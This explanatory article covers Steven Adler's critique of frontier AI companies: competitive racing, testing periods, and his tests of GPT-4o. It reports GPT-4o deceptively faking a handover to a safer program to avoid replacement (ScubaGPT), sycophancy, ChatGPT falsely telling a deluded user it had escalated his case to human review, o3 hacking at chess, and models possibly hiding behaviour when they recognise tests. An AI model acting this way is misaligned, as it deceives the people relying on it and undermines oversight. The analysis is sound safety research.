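# Steven Adler's critique of safety practices at frontier AI companies

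## Adler's work at OpenAI and his argument about the race to AGI

Steven Adler is an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, from December 2020 to mid-November 2024. He led safety work on its products and later its tests for dangerous abilities. Since leaving, he has written a newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, about the safety practices of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general AI models and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. He has also published his own tests of OpenAI's model GPT-4o and a study of a user whom ChatGPT drew into delusion. In May 2026 he co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. Much of this work rests on his argument that competition pushes companies and countries into risks they would avoid if they had no rivals.

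Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and values its developers intend. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would cause serious harm, such as help build a biological weapon. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest.

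### Four years at OpenAI

Adler came to OpenAI from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit where he had been chief of staff, according to MATS's profile *Steven Adler*. He recalled in a spring 2025 podcast, Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, that the company then had about 180 employees. Within about a week of his arrival, his manager, Mira Murati, told him that a group of colleagues was leaving to found Anthropic. Adler, who stresses that his knowledge is second-hand, understands that the group thought OpenAI had started selling AI too early and without adequate controls, but did not oppose selling it as such.

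Adler first worked on product safety. When he arrived, OpenAI had no content policy and its filter for harmful text was very inaccurate. He adjusted the filter's thresholds, then worked on its replacements. He then led the deployment of GPT-4 from shortly before the model finished training until OpenAI approved the first early uses. After that he moved to the governance team, where he and Rosie Campbell led the dangerous-capability evaluations. His last projects were on the safety of AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions; preparation for AGI; and "personhood credentials", a way for people to prove online that they are real without giving up their privacy.

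Adler's evaluation work taught him how easily a test can understate a danger. He told Cognitive Revolution that GPT-3.5 often failed tasks because it misplaced a bracket in a structured file. Simple supporting software can fix this kind of reliability error, so an evaluator who tests only the bare model may report that it cannot do something that a determined user could get it to do within days. Careful testing includes trying such software, which takes time that competition makes scarce.

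Adler announced his departure on X on 27 January 2025. He wrote that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development" and that, when he thought about saving for retirement, he wondered whether humanity would get that far. Nolan (2025), in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, described Adler's departure as one of a series of exits by OpenAI safety staff. Jan Leike, who co-led the company's team on controlling very capable AI, left in 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

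### The race argument

Adler's post of 27 January contains his whole argument in a few lines, starting from the technical premise that "No lab has a solution to AI alignment today." He expanded on this eight months later in a podcast interview, Frazier and Adler's *The State of AI Safety with Steven Adler* (2025). He pointed out that OpenAI had tried and failed to stop its models from flattering users, so developers could hardly count on instilling the right goals in far more capable systems. He also cited work by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's model o3 sometimes resorted to hacking when it could not beat a strong chess program fairly. He acknowledged that such experiments don't translate perfectly to the real world.

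Adler's next premise is that a company that stops to solve a safety problem cannot make its rivals stop, so a less careful company may catch up or overtake it. He told Frazier that frontier companies equate losing the lead with losing their influence over how AI develops. Even a company that cares about safety therefore has a reason to stay in front, and it takes only the precautions that don't threaten its lead. Every company speeds up as a result, which leaves less time to solve alignment. Adler calls this "regretful racing," in which each party might sincerely prefer a slower pace but controls only its own.

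Adler's evidence comes partly from his time at OpenAI. He told Cognitive Revolution that when another developer allowed some use of its models without a safeguard, OpenAI considered this in its own decision, reasoning that one more company doing the same would add little harm. Each company can reason this way in turn until none keeps the safeguard. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI also asked a panel of expert forecasters how different kinds of launch would affect the public reception, because some staff feared that the release would set off a race even if the model itself was safe. These are one insider's recollections, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a public example on the day of Adler's post. Nolan reports that Altman responded to a strong new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek by promising to bring some OpenAI releases forward.

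Good intentions may not be enough, as an example with invented numbers (not Adler's own) shows. Companies A and B compete for a market worth 100. If both are careful or both rush, they split it evenly. If only one rushes, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Rushing makes a disaster more likely, and a disaster leaves both with nothing.

| Choices | Chance of disaster | A's expected value | B's expected value |
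|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 2% | 50 × 0.98 = 49 | 49 |
| A rushes, B is careful | 10% | 80 × 0.90 = 72 | 20 × 0.90 = 18 |
| A is careful, B rushes | 10% | 18 | 72 |
| Both rush | 20% | 50 × 0.80 = 40 | 40 |

If B is careful, A expects 72 from rushing and 49 from being careful. If B rushes, A expects 40 from rushing and 18 from being careful. A therefore does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both rush and end up with 40, although each could have had 49 if both had been careful. Economists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. The risk of disaster also rises from 2% to 20% for the public, which has no say in the decision.

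Each company's best choice depends heavily on how dangerous it believes rushing is. Suppose the chance of disaster is 40% when one company rushes and 50% when both do. A company with a careful rival now has an expected payoff of 48 from rushing, slightly less than the 49 from being careful too. If the rival rushes, the company still does better by rushing (25) than by holding back (12). Each company would therefore be careful if it were sure the other would be too. A believable assurance could then be enough to secure restraint, whereas the lower risks in the table call for an enforced rule. The remedies Adler proposed in 2025 include both kinds.

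### A minimum testing period

On 16 April 2025 Adler published *A "minimum testing period" for frontier AI*, which proposes that every frontier developer spend a fixed period on safety tests between having a model ready and releasing it. If all of them must wait, nobody gains a head start by skipping the tests. In conversation with Frazier, he spoke of a norm of "at least a few weeks" because some tests take that long, whereas companies increasingly want to release a model within days of having it ready.

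The figure is close to the one in the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a survey of release schedules, miclchen cites this guideline and reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave no formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long.

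A waiting period protects the public only once a model is released, but a model can do damage before then. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) recommends testing before a company uses a model widely in-house, along with internal monitoring and better forecasts of what the next model will be able to do. Adler agrees, and told Frazier that the riskiest moment may be when a company's engineers first let a new model write code, including the security code that keeps the model confined. He also warned that checks tied to release could lead companies to delay both testing and release while they keep using the model internally. Twelve days before his post on testing periods, Adler published another urging companies to monitor their internal AI use, and the two proposals work better together.

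Companies could also race to start the waiting period sooner by declaring a less finished model ready. And weeks of waiting do little good if testers lack proper access to the model. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), outside evaluators in July 2026 still depended on access that companies granted voluntarily, often for short periods and through limited interfaces. One interviewee said that for evaluators this means "you have to stay on their good side."

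### Minimum practices in place of a "race to the top"

Anthropic has long promoted the hope that competition will make AI safer. In a "race to the top", a leading company shows that safety attracts customers, and its rivals must then match it. Adler replied on 30 April 2025 with *Don't rely on a "race to the top"*. He accepts that market pressure fixes some faults, especially those that annoy customers, but argues that it does not bring every developer up to an adequate standard. Anthropic cites its own safety framework, a published policy on handling dangerous capabilities, as a success of this approach, but Meta took another 17 months to publish one.

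He gave Cognitive Revolution a further reason. In a safe competition, a company that is losing badly would drop out, but one that believes winning matters enormously has reason to take larger and larger gambles as it falls behind. The total risk therefore depends heavily on the most desperate company, and we can infer little about it from how the best one behaves.

Adler therefore wants to "lift up the floor" with minimum safety practices that governments write and enforce for every frontier developer. He compares this to car safety testing, in which carmakers in the United States crash their vehicles into a wall at a standard 35 miles per hour. Some AI companies, he told Frazier, in effect drive into the wall at 10 and report that all is well, or skip the rollover test because they say there is no evidence that their car can roll over. This remedy is harder to apply to AI because engineers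 know how to crash a car in a way that predicts real accidents, while AI models keep outgrowing the tests that researchers devise for them. Tests fixed in law today could soon measure very little, but letting companies choose their own would invite tests as weak as the 10-mile-per-hour crash.

Frazier raised the concern that such requirements would hold back progress. He suggested that the harms are often speculative, while the benefits are already tangible, such as new building materials that reflect heat or earlier detection of natural disasters. Adler answered that the calculation should weigh the good and bad effects on society, not on the companies' own accounts. He noted that some neglected precautions take almost no time or money, as his test of ChatGPT for sycophancy took about an hour and 20 cents. He conceded that bans are often inefficient and that some safety measures will not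 be worthwhile. On 23 July 2025 he published an essay whose title expresses the same position, *AI safety and progress don't have to be enemies*. Such quick, inexpensive precautions are easier to agree on than a delay of several weeks for every new model, which has real drawbacks. People who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is will also disagree about whether that delay is justified.

### "Contain and verify" between the United States and China

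The most common objection to slowing down is that it would hand the lead to China, since rules in one country do not bind companies in another. Anthropic raises the underlying concern in an essay on AI leadership in 2028, arguing that if authoritarian governments overtake the democracies, they will shape the rules for AI and use the best models for large-scale repression.

Adler thinks it is reasonable for the United States to want to stay ahead in AI, but he disputes that reaching AGI first would end the competition. Unlike in a race, the country that is behind can keep developing its systems. Even if American systems stayed stronger forever, he told Frazier, China's could still become capable enough to wreck American infrastructure through cyberattacks. Each country therefore has an interest in keeping the other below certain capabilities, whoever leads. This reasoning underlies Adler's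 post of 22 May 2025, *"Contain and verify" is the real endgame of US-China AI competition*.

Under the proposal, both governments would accept limits on developing powerful AI and let each other check compliance. Adler considers the checking underdeveloped because researchers have paid little attention to how one country could confirm that another is not building AGI. The think tank IFP has since recommended that the US government and industry set up a consortium to develop verification technology, run prize competitions and build a data centre whose activity outsiders can fully verify. A treaty would need the results of this proposed research.

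It would also need two willing governments. In a July 2026 analysis, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) judges that mutually binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably not possible for now. It recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own security whatever the other does. Adler's favourite precedent, the agreement between the United States and China to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, shows how limited the common ground is. He considers this use of AI easy to give up because neither side had much to gain from it. He knows that both have much to gain from the most capable AI, and describes the task as finding ways to make cheating on other agreements equally unrewarding.

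Other writers dispute the China objection on different grounds. LawAI rejects the case for racing "at every step" and holds that a race would harm both countries even if they were evenly matched. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the competition by perhaps 1–2%. That estimate covers modest rules such as testing requirements, not a unilateral halt, which Adler does not propose.

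Frazier raised a subtler objection, that China might gladly sign a pact against AGI and then win by spreading cheap, openly available models around the world. Adler replied that this assumes the United States would be giving up a safe victory, when nobody yet knows how to build such systems safely. The reply is fair, but it does not answer the point about the spread of Chinese models. A pact on the most advanced systems would not stop American companies from competing with cheap, open models of their own, though.

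### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies can say what they would accept before there is a treaty. Commenting online in 2025 on a hunger strike against AI development, Adler left open whether the strike was a good idea but praised the protesters for asking for conditional commitments, in which a company promises to take some step if named rivals take it too. He wanted companies and governments that reject a safety policy to make clear whether they think it harmful in all circumstances or only harmful to whoever adopts it alone. The distinction matters because those who give the second answer have already agreed in principle to the policy if others adopt it.

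OpenAI's nonprofit charter included a similar idea early on. Adler told Frazier that under its "merge and assist" clause, OpenAI would, in the right circumstances, stop competing with a rival project and help it instead. *Coordinated Pausing* sets out a more detailed scheme, in which several developers pause when dangerous capabilities are discovered. Its versions range from a voluntary pause under public pressure to a legal duty to pause, with a collective agreement and a shared auditor in between.

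A company gives up little by making a conditional promise, which is both the promise's attraction and its main defect. If every company waits for the others to go first, none will act. A company can also set conditions that it expects nobody to meet, or claim afterwards that a rival broke the terms. American competition law is another obstacle. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies even from cooperation that plainly helps safety. In the numerical example, a conditional promise works by itself only when both companies already fear a rush more than they want the lead.

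### The marketing objection and the position in late 2026

By the summer of 2026, many people inside the companies were making Adler's argument. On 28 July, 1,224 employees of frontier companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the statement, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Altman had just paused OpenAI's model training after a security breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. "We may have to pace the rate of AI development," he said, as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

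The linguist Emily Bender argued in *"AI safety" is AI hype* (2024) that talk of AI safety advertises the power of the product and distracts policymakers. Adler answered this charge two years later in an essay that the Roots of Progress Institute's page *Steven Adler* lists as *AI safety warnings are not marketing hype*. He had already given Frazier one argument against it in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that their newest models, without safeguards, could help someone with an ordinary science education do more harm with biological or chemical weapons. Such a finding brings a company costs and scrutiny, and Adler believes OpenAI would happily have reported the opposite.

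The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the fear of extinction from AI is decades old and predates both companies (testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca). He acknowledged that executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. The history rules out the idea that the companies invented the danger as advertising, but it doesn't show that they act on it. In September 2026, the New York politician Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills in several states that would require outside audits, as reported in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was preparing safeguards that no government yet required, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. In *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, Newton (2026) called the companies "lousy messengers" but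 said it would still be foolish to ignore them.

Departures like Adler's have continued. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). A year earlier, Adler had told Frazier why safety should not depend on who works at a company. Executives and circumstances change, he said, so people need a way to trust that an AI system is safe even if they distrust its developer.

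## Adler's tests of GPT-4o for flattery and self-preservation

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users an updated version of GPT-4o, then the chatbot's default model. Within days people had posted many examples of its gushing praise on social media. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) described how the model called her material for an outline "amazing" and "a game-changer", until she wondered if it would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

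OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, disclosed little more than that OpenAI had wanted to improve the model's default personality. In a longer account on 2 May, the company admitted that none of its pre-deployment evaluations had tracked sycophancy. Much of Adler's criticism rests on this admission.

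The omission is strange because OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already had a section against sycophancy. Adler told Goldman he found it concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". After OpenAI's admission, he thanked the company for its candour and hoped that it would now test for every goal in the Spec. Mowshowitz, who quotes this reaction in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* (2025), argues that OpenAI tests for particular faults it has thought of, so it should also search for likely failures that are not yet on its list.

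### How users' ratings can reward flattery

OpenAI shapes a model's manner partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measure things like correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including some to the model's memory of earlier chats, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

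For example, a user might ask for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model might draft a candid reply and a flattering one. The candid reply would score higher on the primary signal, but users would rate the flattering one higher.

| Reply | Primary signal | User rating | Score if ratings count for 20% | Score if ratings count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
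| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The order flips once ratings carry more than a third of the weight. Training repeats such comparisons many times, so a small advantage in the score can grow into a strong habit. The example also suggests why OpenAI's changes looked beneficial one at a time. If two changes each gave ratings another 20% of the weight, both would pass when tested separately, but combining them would produce a model that flatters users.

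People seem to rate flattery highly, even when it does them no good. Cheng (2025) ran two experiments on personal conflicts, with 1,604 participants. Those who dealt with a sycophantic model became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated its answers as better and trusted it more. A thumbs-up records only the user's judgement on reading the answer, so it doesn't measure how the conflict turned out.

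OpenAI's final check before release, an A/B test, had the same bias. In this test, the company gives a new model to a small share of users and compares their ratings, preferences and usage with everyone else's. If people like flattery, the test will approve a model that their ratings have made more flattering. Only some of OpenAI's expert testers raised doubts, because they thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the A/B results were good, and later called this the wrong decision. The programmer Simon Willison considered the decision the biggest mistake of the affair.

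The missing evaluation explains only part of the failure, since OpenAI had a warning and overruled it. It might also have overruled a poor score on a sycophancy test. The company's promised remedy addresses this by treating faults of behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B results look good. As Mowshowitz points out, OpenAI did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

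### "Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?"

On 8 May, ten days after the rollback began, Adler published his own check, *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025). He asked whether the sycophancy had gone away and what a test for it would have shown if OpenAI had run one. He could use suitable evaluations that Anthropic had made freely available online in 2023, which he told Frazier OpenAI had not run.

In tests for flattery, the evaluator usually tells the model a user's opinion and then asks a question related to it. The evaluator repeats the question with the opposite opinion, or with none, and counts how often the model's answer moves towards the user's. This comparison is essential because a model may agree with a user who is right, such as one who says the Earth is round.

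Adler called his results "extremely weird" in the post's subtitle, as listed in the archive of his *Clear-Eyed AI*. *What Happens If You Tell ChatGPT You're Quitting Your Job*, by Tangermann, reports that he concluded ChatGPT's sycophancy problems were "far from fixed" and that OpenAI might even have "over-corrected". Both can be true because a model's answers can shift toward the user's opinion or away from it. On questions with no right answer, where users are equally likely to favour either side, a model that ignores the user's opinion will agree about 50% of the time. A model that agrees 90% of the time is flattering users, while one that agrees only 10% of the time is contrarian, and its answers depend just as heavily on the user's opinion. A developer who checked only for a low rate of agreement would miss the contrarian model's problem.

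This complicates Adler's use of the test as his example of a neglected precaution that costs almost nothing. The low price shows that cost was no excuse for neglecting it, but is weaker evidence that the test would have stopped the April update. Someone at OpenAI would still have had to interpret an odd set of results and then persuade colleagues to delay a model that users liked. Adler's own view in May was closer to this gloomier one. He described the future of AI as "high-stakes guess-and-check", in which a developer changes a model, checks whether it now follows the intended goals, and can never be sure of having tried all the variations that matter.

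Informal trials from the same month also gave inconsistent results. Tangermann reports that ChatGPT told one Reddit user not to quit his job to match spare lids with spare jars. It also warned Futurism's staff that a scheme for pooling the coins in people's piggy banks could cost more in postage than it collected. But when they proposed a business peeling other people's oranges, it called the idea fun and congratulated them on leaving their jobs to pursue it. These few chats can't establish how often ChatGPT flattered users, but they show that a tester could have judged the problem solved or unsolved depending on which idea they tried first.

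Adler also criticised how OpenAI found out about the problem. He thought the company had been unaware of its extent until people complained on Reddit and Twitter, and that AI companies were far from being able to monitor the volume of conversations they handle. OpenAI says it spent two days watching early usage and internal signals, but these included user feedback, and the model was already in general use by then.

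### Whether flattery becomes harder to see

"You can tell the model to not be sycophantic," Adler told Goldman, but he suspected that it might learn to avoid flattery only where people would notice it. If raters in training penalise the flattery they can spot, they lower the score of gushing praise but not that of a quiet, well-phrased endorsement.

OpenAI's emergency fix was roughly this kind of instruction. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted what he said were the system prompts from before and after the change. The old prompt included an instruction to match the user's "vibe", and the new one included an instruction to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Such an instruction can make the model sound less enthusiastic about a business plan without changing its judgment of the plan. OpenAI relied on the new prompt only briefly, because the rollback replaced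 the model itself.

Adler made the remark a week before he published his test, so it was a prediction from experience. Testing it would require measuring how often a model flatters users before and after such an instruction, in both obvious and subtle cases. If he is right, flattery should fall much more in the obvious cases. An overall sign of over-correction can't settle the question, because it could come from a model that has learned to disagree in obvious tests or from one that has become contrarian everywhere. ChatGPT's enthusiasm for the orange-peeling business counts slightly against his prediction, since that flattery was obvious.

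Research on other models makes the worry more credible. Cheng measured how often 11 leading models explicitly endorsed what a user had done, and compared this with the judgements of people who read the same accounts. The models endorsed the user's actions 50% more often than people did, including in cases that involved manipulation or deception. The researchers also varied the tone while keeping the content the same, but this made no difference to the results, as a co-author explained in a Fortune report (2026). A measured reply can therefore mislead someone as effectively as a gushing one. This shows that inconspicuous sycophancy exists and has effects, but not that telling models to stop flattering produced it.

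### The ScubaGPT experiment

A month later Adler tested GPT-4o for self-preservation, the tendency to avoid being shut down or replaced. He published the results on 11 June 2025 as *Would ChatGPT risk your life to avoid getting shut down?* *ChatGPT will avoid being shut down in some life-threatening scenarios* (Zeff, 2025) describes the main set-up. Adler told GPT-4o to play "ScubaGPT", software that divers rely on for their safety. He then told it he wanted to replace ScubaGPT with a program that made better decisions in life-threatening situations. The model could either replace itself with the safer program or make the user believe it had done so while staying in place.

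Adler wrote several versions of the story. In one, the model was a pilot's safety software. In others, it helped people with diabetes avoid dangerous blood sugar levels or worked out how to keep soldiers safe on a battlefield, according to Audacy's *ChatGPT could self preserve even at the risk of it's user*. Averaged across several scenarios, GPT-4o chose to pretend as much as 72% of the time, but in some scenarios it did so only 18% of the time. Adler stressed that the use and the framing made a large difference.

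That spread matters as much as the higher number. A gap of 54 points would be very unlikely to arise by chance, even with only 25 runs on each side. It is also hard to reconcile with a strong and steady drive to survive, which should show up whether the user is a diver or a pilot. GPT-4o's choice evidently depended on details of the story that have little to do with whether deceiving the user is acceptable. That inconsistency is itself a problem for anyone who has to rely on such a system. Adler told Zeff that AI systems "respond super strangely to different prompts" and that people should not assume a model has their best interests at heart.

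A model that chose at random would pretend to hand over half the time, so against that baseline 72% is a moderate preference for staying and 18% a clear preference for handing over. For safety, the right baseline is zero, because no sensible developer wants a dive computer that deceives the diver half the time. The order of the options can also distort the figures, since language models sometimes favour an answer because of its position. A model that always picked the first option would appear to prefer staying in one order and handing over in the other. Evaluators have to run each scenario in both orders and average the results to cancel this effect.

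Adler did not find the behaviour in o3, a more advanced OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering. He suggested that this might be due to OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", in which the model reasons about the company's safety policies before it replies, a step that GPT-4o lacked. The explanation is plausible, but o3 sometimes resorted to hacking in Palisade Research's chess experiments, so it did not behave well in every situation. A stronger model may also be better at working out which answer a tester wants.

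A forced choice works well for comparisons because the options stay fixed. Adler could change the setting or the model, see how the answers changed, and count the results without having to interpret long conversations. But he wrote the deceptive option himself, so GPT-4o never had to think of faking a handover, plan how to do it, or keep it up while a suspicious user asked questions. It also couldn't ask for confirmation or alert a person, as a well-behaved system might in practice. The 72% therefore measures how often the model endorsed a deception it was offered, and doesn't estimate how often a deployed model would deceive anyone.

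### Role-play, fiction and test awareness

Critics can object that GPT-4o was only playing a part. Adler told it to be ScubaGPT, and it continued a story about a machine that faces replacement. Its training data contain plenty of science fiction in which such machines fight back, so the most likely continuation may be one in which the machine resists.

The scenario gives this objection some support. The usual theoretical reason to expect self-preservation is that a system can hardly achieve its goal once it is switched off. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because systems with very different goals would all have the same reason to keep running. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* rejects the idea as a false analogy with living things, and argues that people can give properly designed AI systems conditional goals that remain under outside control.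 Even if instrumental convergence is sound, it would not explain Adler's result. If ScubaGPT's goal is to keep divers safe and the new program does that better, the goal is a reason to let the new program take over. A model that only pretends to do so is either placing some value on its own survival or imitating characters who do, and imitation is the simpler explanation.

That objection is only partly reassuring, because companies routinely build products the way Adler set up his tests, by giving a general model a name, a role and some instructions. If a model in the role of safety software acts like a film villain because stories usually go that way, the diver is in the same danger as if the model really wanted to survive. The objection therefore weakens any claim about what GPT-4o wants, but the practical worry remains. Developers may, however, be able to train away a habit of imitation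 more easily than a goal that the model pursues in every setting.

Test awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a more serious difficulty. When Adler showed ChatGPT the ScubaGPT scenario and asked whether it was a test, ChatGPT answered yes almost 100% of the time. Adler wrote, in a passage that Audacy quotes, that the results "could be less concerning" because the model might choose differently if it believed the stakes were real.

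The near-perfect score may overstate how often the model thought it was being tested while making its choice, because asking whether something is a test invites a yes. A useful control would be to ask the same question about ordinary requests from real users. If the model called most of those tests too, the score would be weak evidence that it can distinguish tests from real use.

If GPT-4o did recognise the test, it may have treated the scenario as a game in which nobody could drown, and the 72% would then overstate the danger. But if it had been answering to make a good impression, we would expect better choices, and GPT-4o often picked the plainly worse option. Adler's larger concern, as Zeff reports it, is that future models will recognise tests and use that knowledge to hide how they would otherwise behave. That possibility makes o3's clean record harder to interpret than GPT-4o's poor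 one, because a safe model and a deceptive one would both behave well in an obvious test.

Adler called self-preservation a real concern today, "just not in a catastrophic sense", and acknowledged that almost nobody relied on GPT-4o in such situations. He recommended that companies test more rigorously before deployment and build better systems for detecting this behaviour in use. Zeff notes that Adler had not shown OpenAI the work before publishing it and that the company offered no immediate comment. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) discusses research by others in which leading models took harmful steps in simulations to avoid shutdown or replacement.

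### Sycophancy after GPT-4o

Both of Adler's tests were of GPT-4o, which ChatGPT no longer offers. OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in August 2025, brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days because many of them protested, and removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026. The protests fit the account of the April update, because many users had grown attached to the warm manner that made the model a problem.

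Sycophancy has persisted since the April update. In 2026 Anthropic published figures for its own model, Claude, which Willison quotes. It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, rising to 25% when they asked about relationships and 38% when they asked about spirituality. On these subjects, a model cannot look up the right answer and often has only the user's account to rely on. A low average can therefore hide a high rate among the people most likely to act on what they read. Anthropic's figures are not comparable with Adler's test, which used ready-made questions, or with Cheng's, which covered models available in 2025. But they come from real conversations, where the April update caused harm and which OpenAI's evaluations had not covered.

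Models also differ a good deal from one another. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes a study in which researchers at City University of New York and King's College London simulated a user with symptoms of psychosis and compared how several chatbots responded. Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model tried to slow the conversation down. Whether a model flatters a vulnerable user therefore depends at least partly on its developer's choices.

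## How ChatGPT fed one user's delusion, and the dispute over OpenAI's assurances

In May 2025, soon after OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update, a 47-year-old Canadian named Allan Brooks came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. Brooks ran a small business and had no history of mental illness. Over three weeks, he and ChatGPT exchanged more than a million words in about 300 hours. The chatbot persuaded him that his formula had limitless potential and that the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025).

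Brooks kept asking ChatGPT whether the discovery was real, and it assured him more than fifty times that it was, according to a psychiatric write-up of the case by Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues. He went without food and sleep to keep chatting, and emailed safety officials across North America about the danger. Eventually he consulted another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which helped him see that the discovery was false.

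A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far. After weeks of agreeing with Brooks, ChatGPT was likely to keep agreeing, so asking it again gave him no independent check. Gemini answered without that history. The fresh start may have mattered more than the choice of product, because Gemini was among the chatbots that encouraged a simulated user's delusions in the study by City University of New York and King's College London.

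### Running OpenAI's own tools on the transcript

Adler read about Brooks in the *New York Times*, contacted him and obtained the full transcript, which is longer than all seven Harry Potter books combined. He published his analysis on 2 October 2025. To test whether OpenAI could have noticed what was happening, he used software that the company had already released.

The software consists of safety classifiers, which automatically label chat messages that have a given trait. OpenAI's researchers built them for a study they ran with the MIT Media Lab on users' emotional well-being. In the method described in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a language model receives a snippet of conversation with the last message marked, and one question about that message, such as whether the assistant calls the user by a pet name. The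 model answers yes, no or unsure, using the earlier messages only as context.

The original set has 25 classifiers. Five check a whole conversation for broad themes such as loneliness or dependence. The other 20 look for specific signs, but only in conversations where one of the five has detected a related theme. OpenAI later added a larger set of 53. The two labels in Adler's published results are not in the original set, so he probably took them from the larger one.

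Adler ran some of the classifiers on a sample of 200 messages. More than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness, according to Zeff (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. ChatGPT agreed that Brooks was a genius who could save the world.

Phang and colleagues warn that the classifiers make mistakes and are meant to describe patterns of use, not to give a precise account of individual interactions. They also identify a bias toward flagging long conversations, because in most of their analysis a single flagged message was enough to flag the whole conversation. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, a 200-message conversation has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. This bias does not affect Adler's figures, because he counted the share of messages flagged, and a 1% error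 rate could not produce a result of 85%.

A classifier that applies the label "unwavering agreement" too readily could also produce this result. Running the same classifiers on ordinary chats would test for this, since someone planning a holiday or fixing a spreadsheet may also get agreement in most replies, often because they are right. Without that comparison, Adler's result shows that ChatGPT hardly ever contradicted Brooks, but not that the classifiers would have picked him out from millions of other users. Adler also chose the transcript because it had gone badly wrong, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens. It does prove that a conversation could go this wrong for three weeks without any safeguard stopping it.

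Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers capable of detecting the problem but their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". His claim is more definite than the public evidence supports. Zeff considered it unclear whether OpenAI was running such classifiers on users' conversations at the time.

### False promises of a human review

Once Brooks realised the discovery was worthless, he told ChatGPT to report itself to OpenAI. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". When he asked for proof, it said that phrases such as "I've been manipulated" automatically triggered a critical flag. It also assured him that OpenAI's safety and moderation teams would review the session, according to Landymore in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*.

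None of this was true. ChatGPT could not start a human review or see whether OpenAI's automatic systems had flagged anything. Its claims were so insistent that Adler, after four years at OpenAI, wondered if the company had added the ability since he left. He asked, and OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

This finding is stronger than the classifier results because it needs no comparison group. The transcript contains the claims, and OpenAI confirmed they were false. The deception was also dangerous in itself, since someone who believes help is coming has less reason to look for it elsewhere.

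Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team himself and got several automated messages before he reached a person. He described the severe psychological effect on him and included excerpts from the chats, but the replies were largely generic, and one explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. Adler found that support staff did not pass the case to the company's Trust & Safety team. He told Nolan that users still hope someone at the company is catching the worst cases, but that this human safeguard appeared to have failed Brooks.

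### What Adler asked chatbot makers to change

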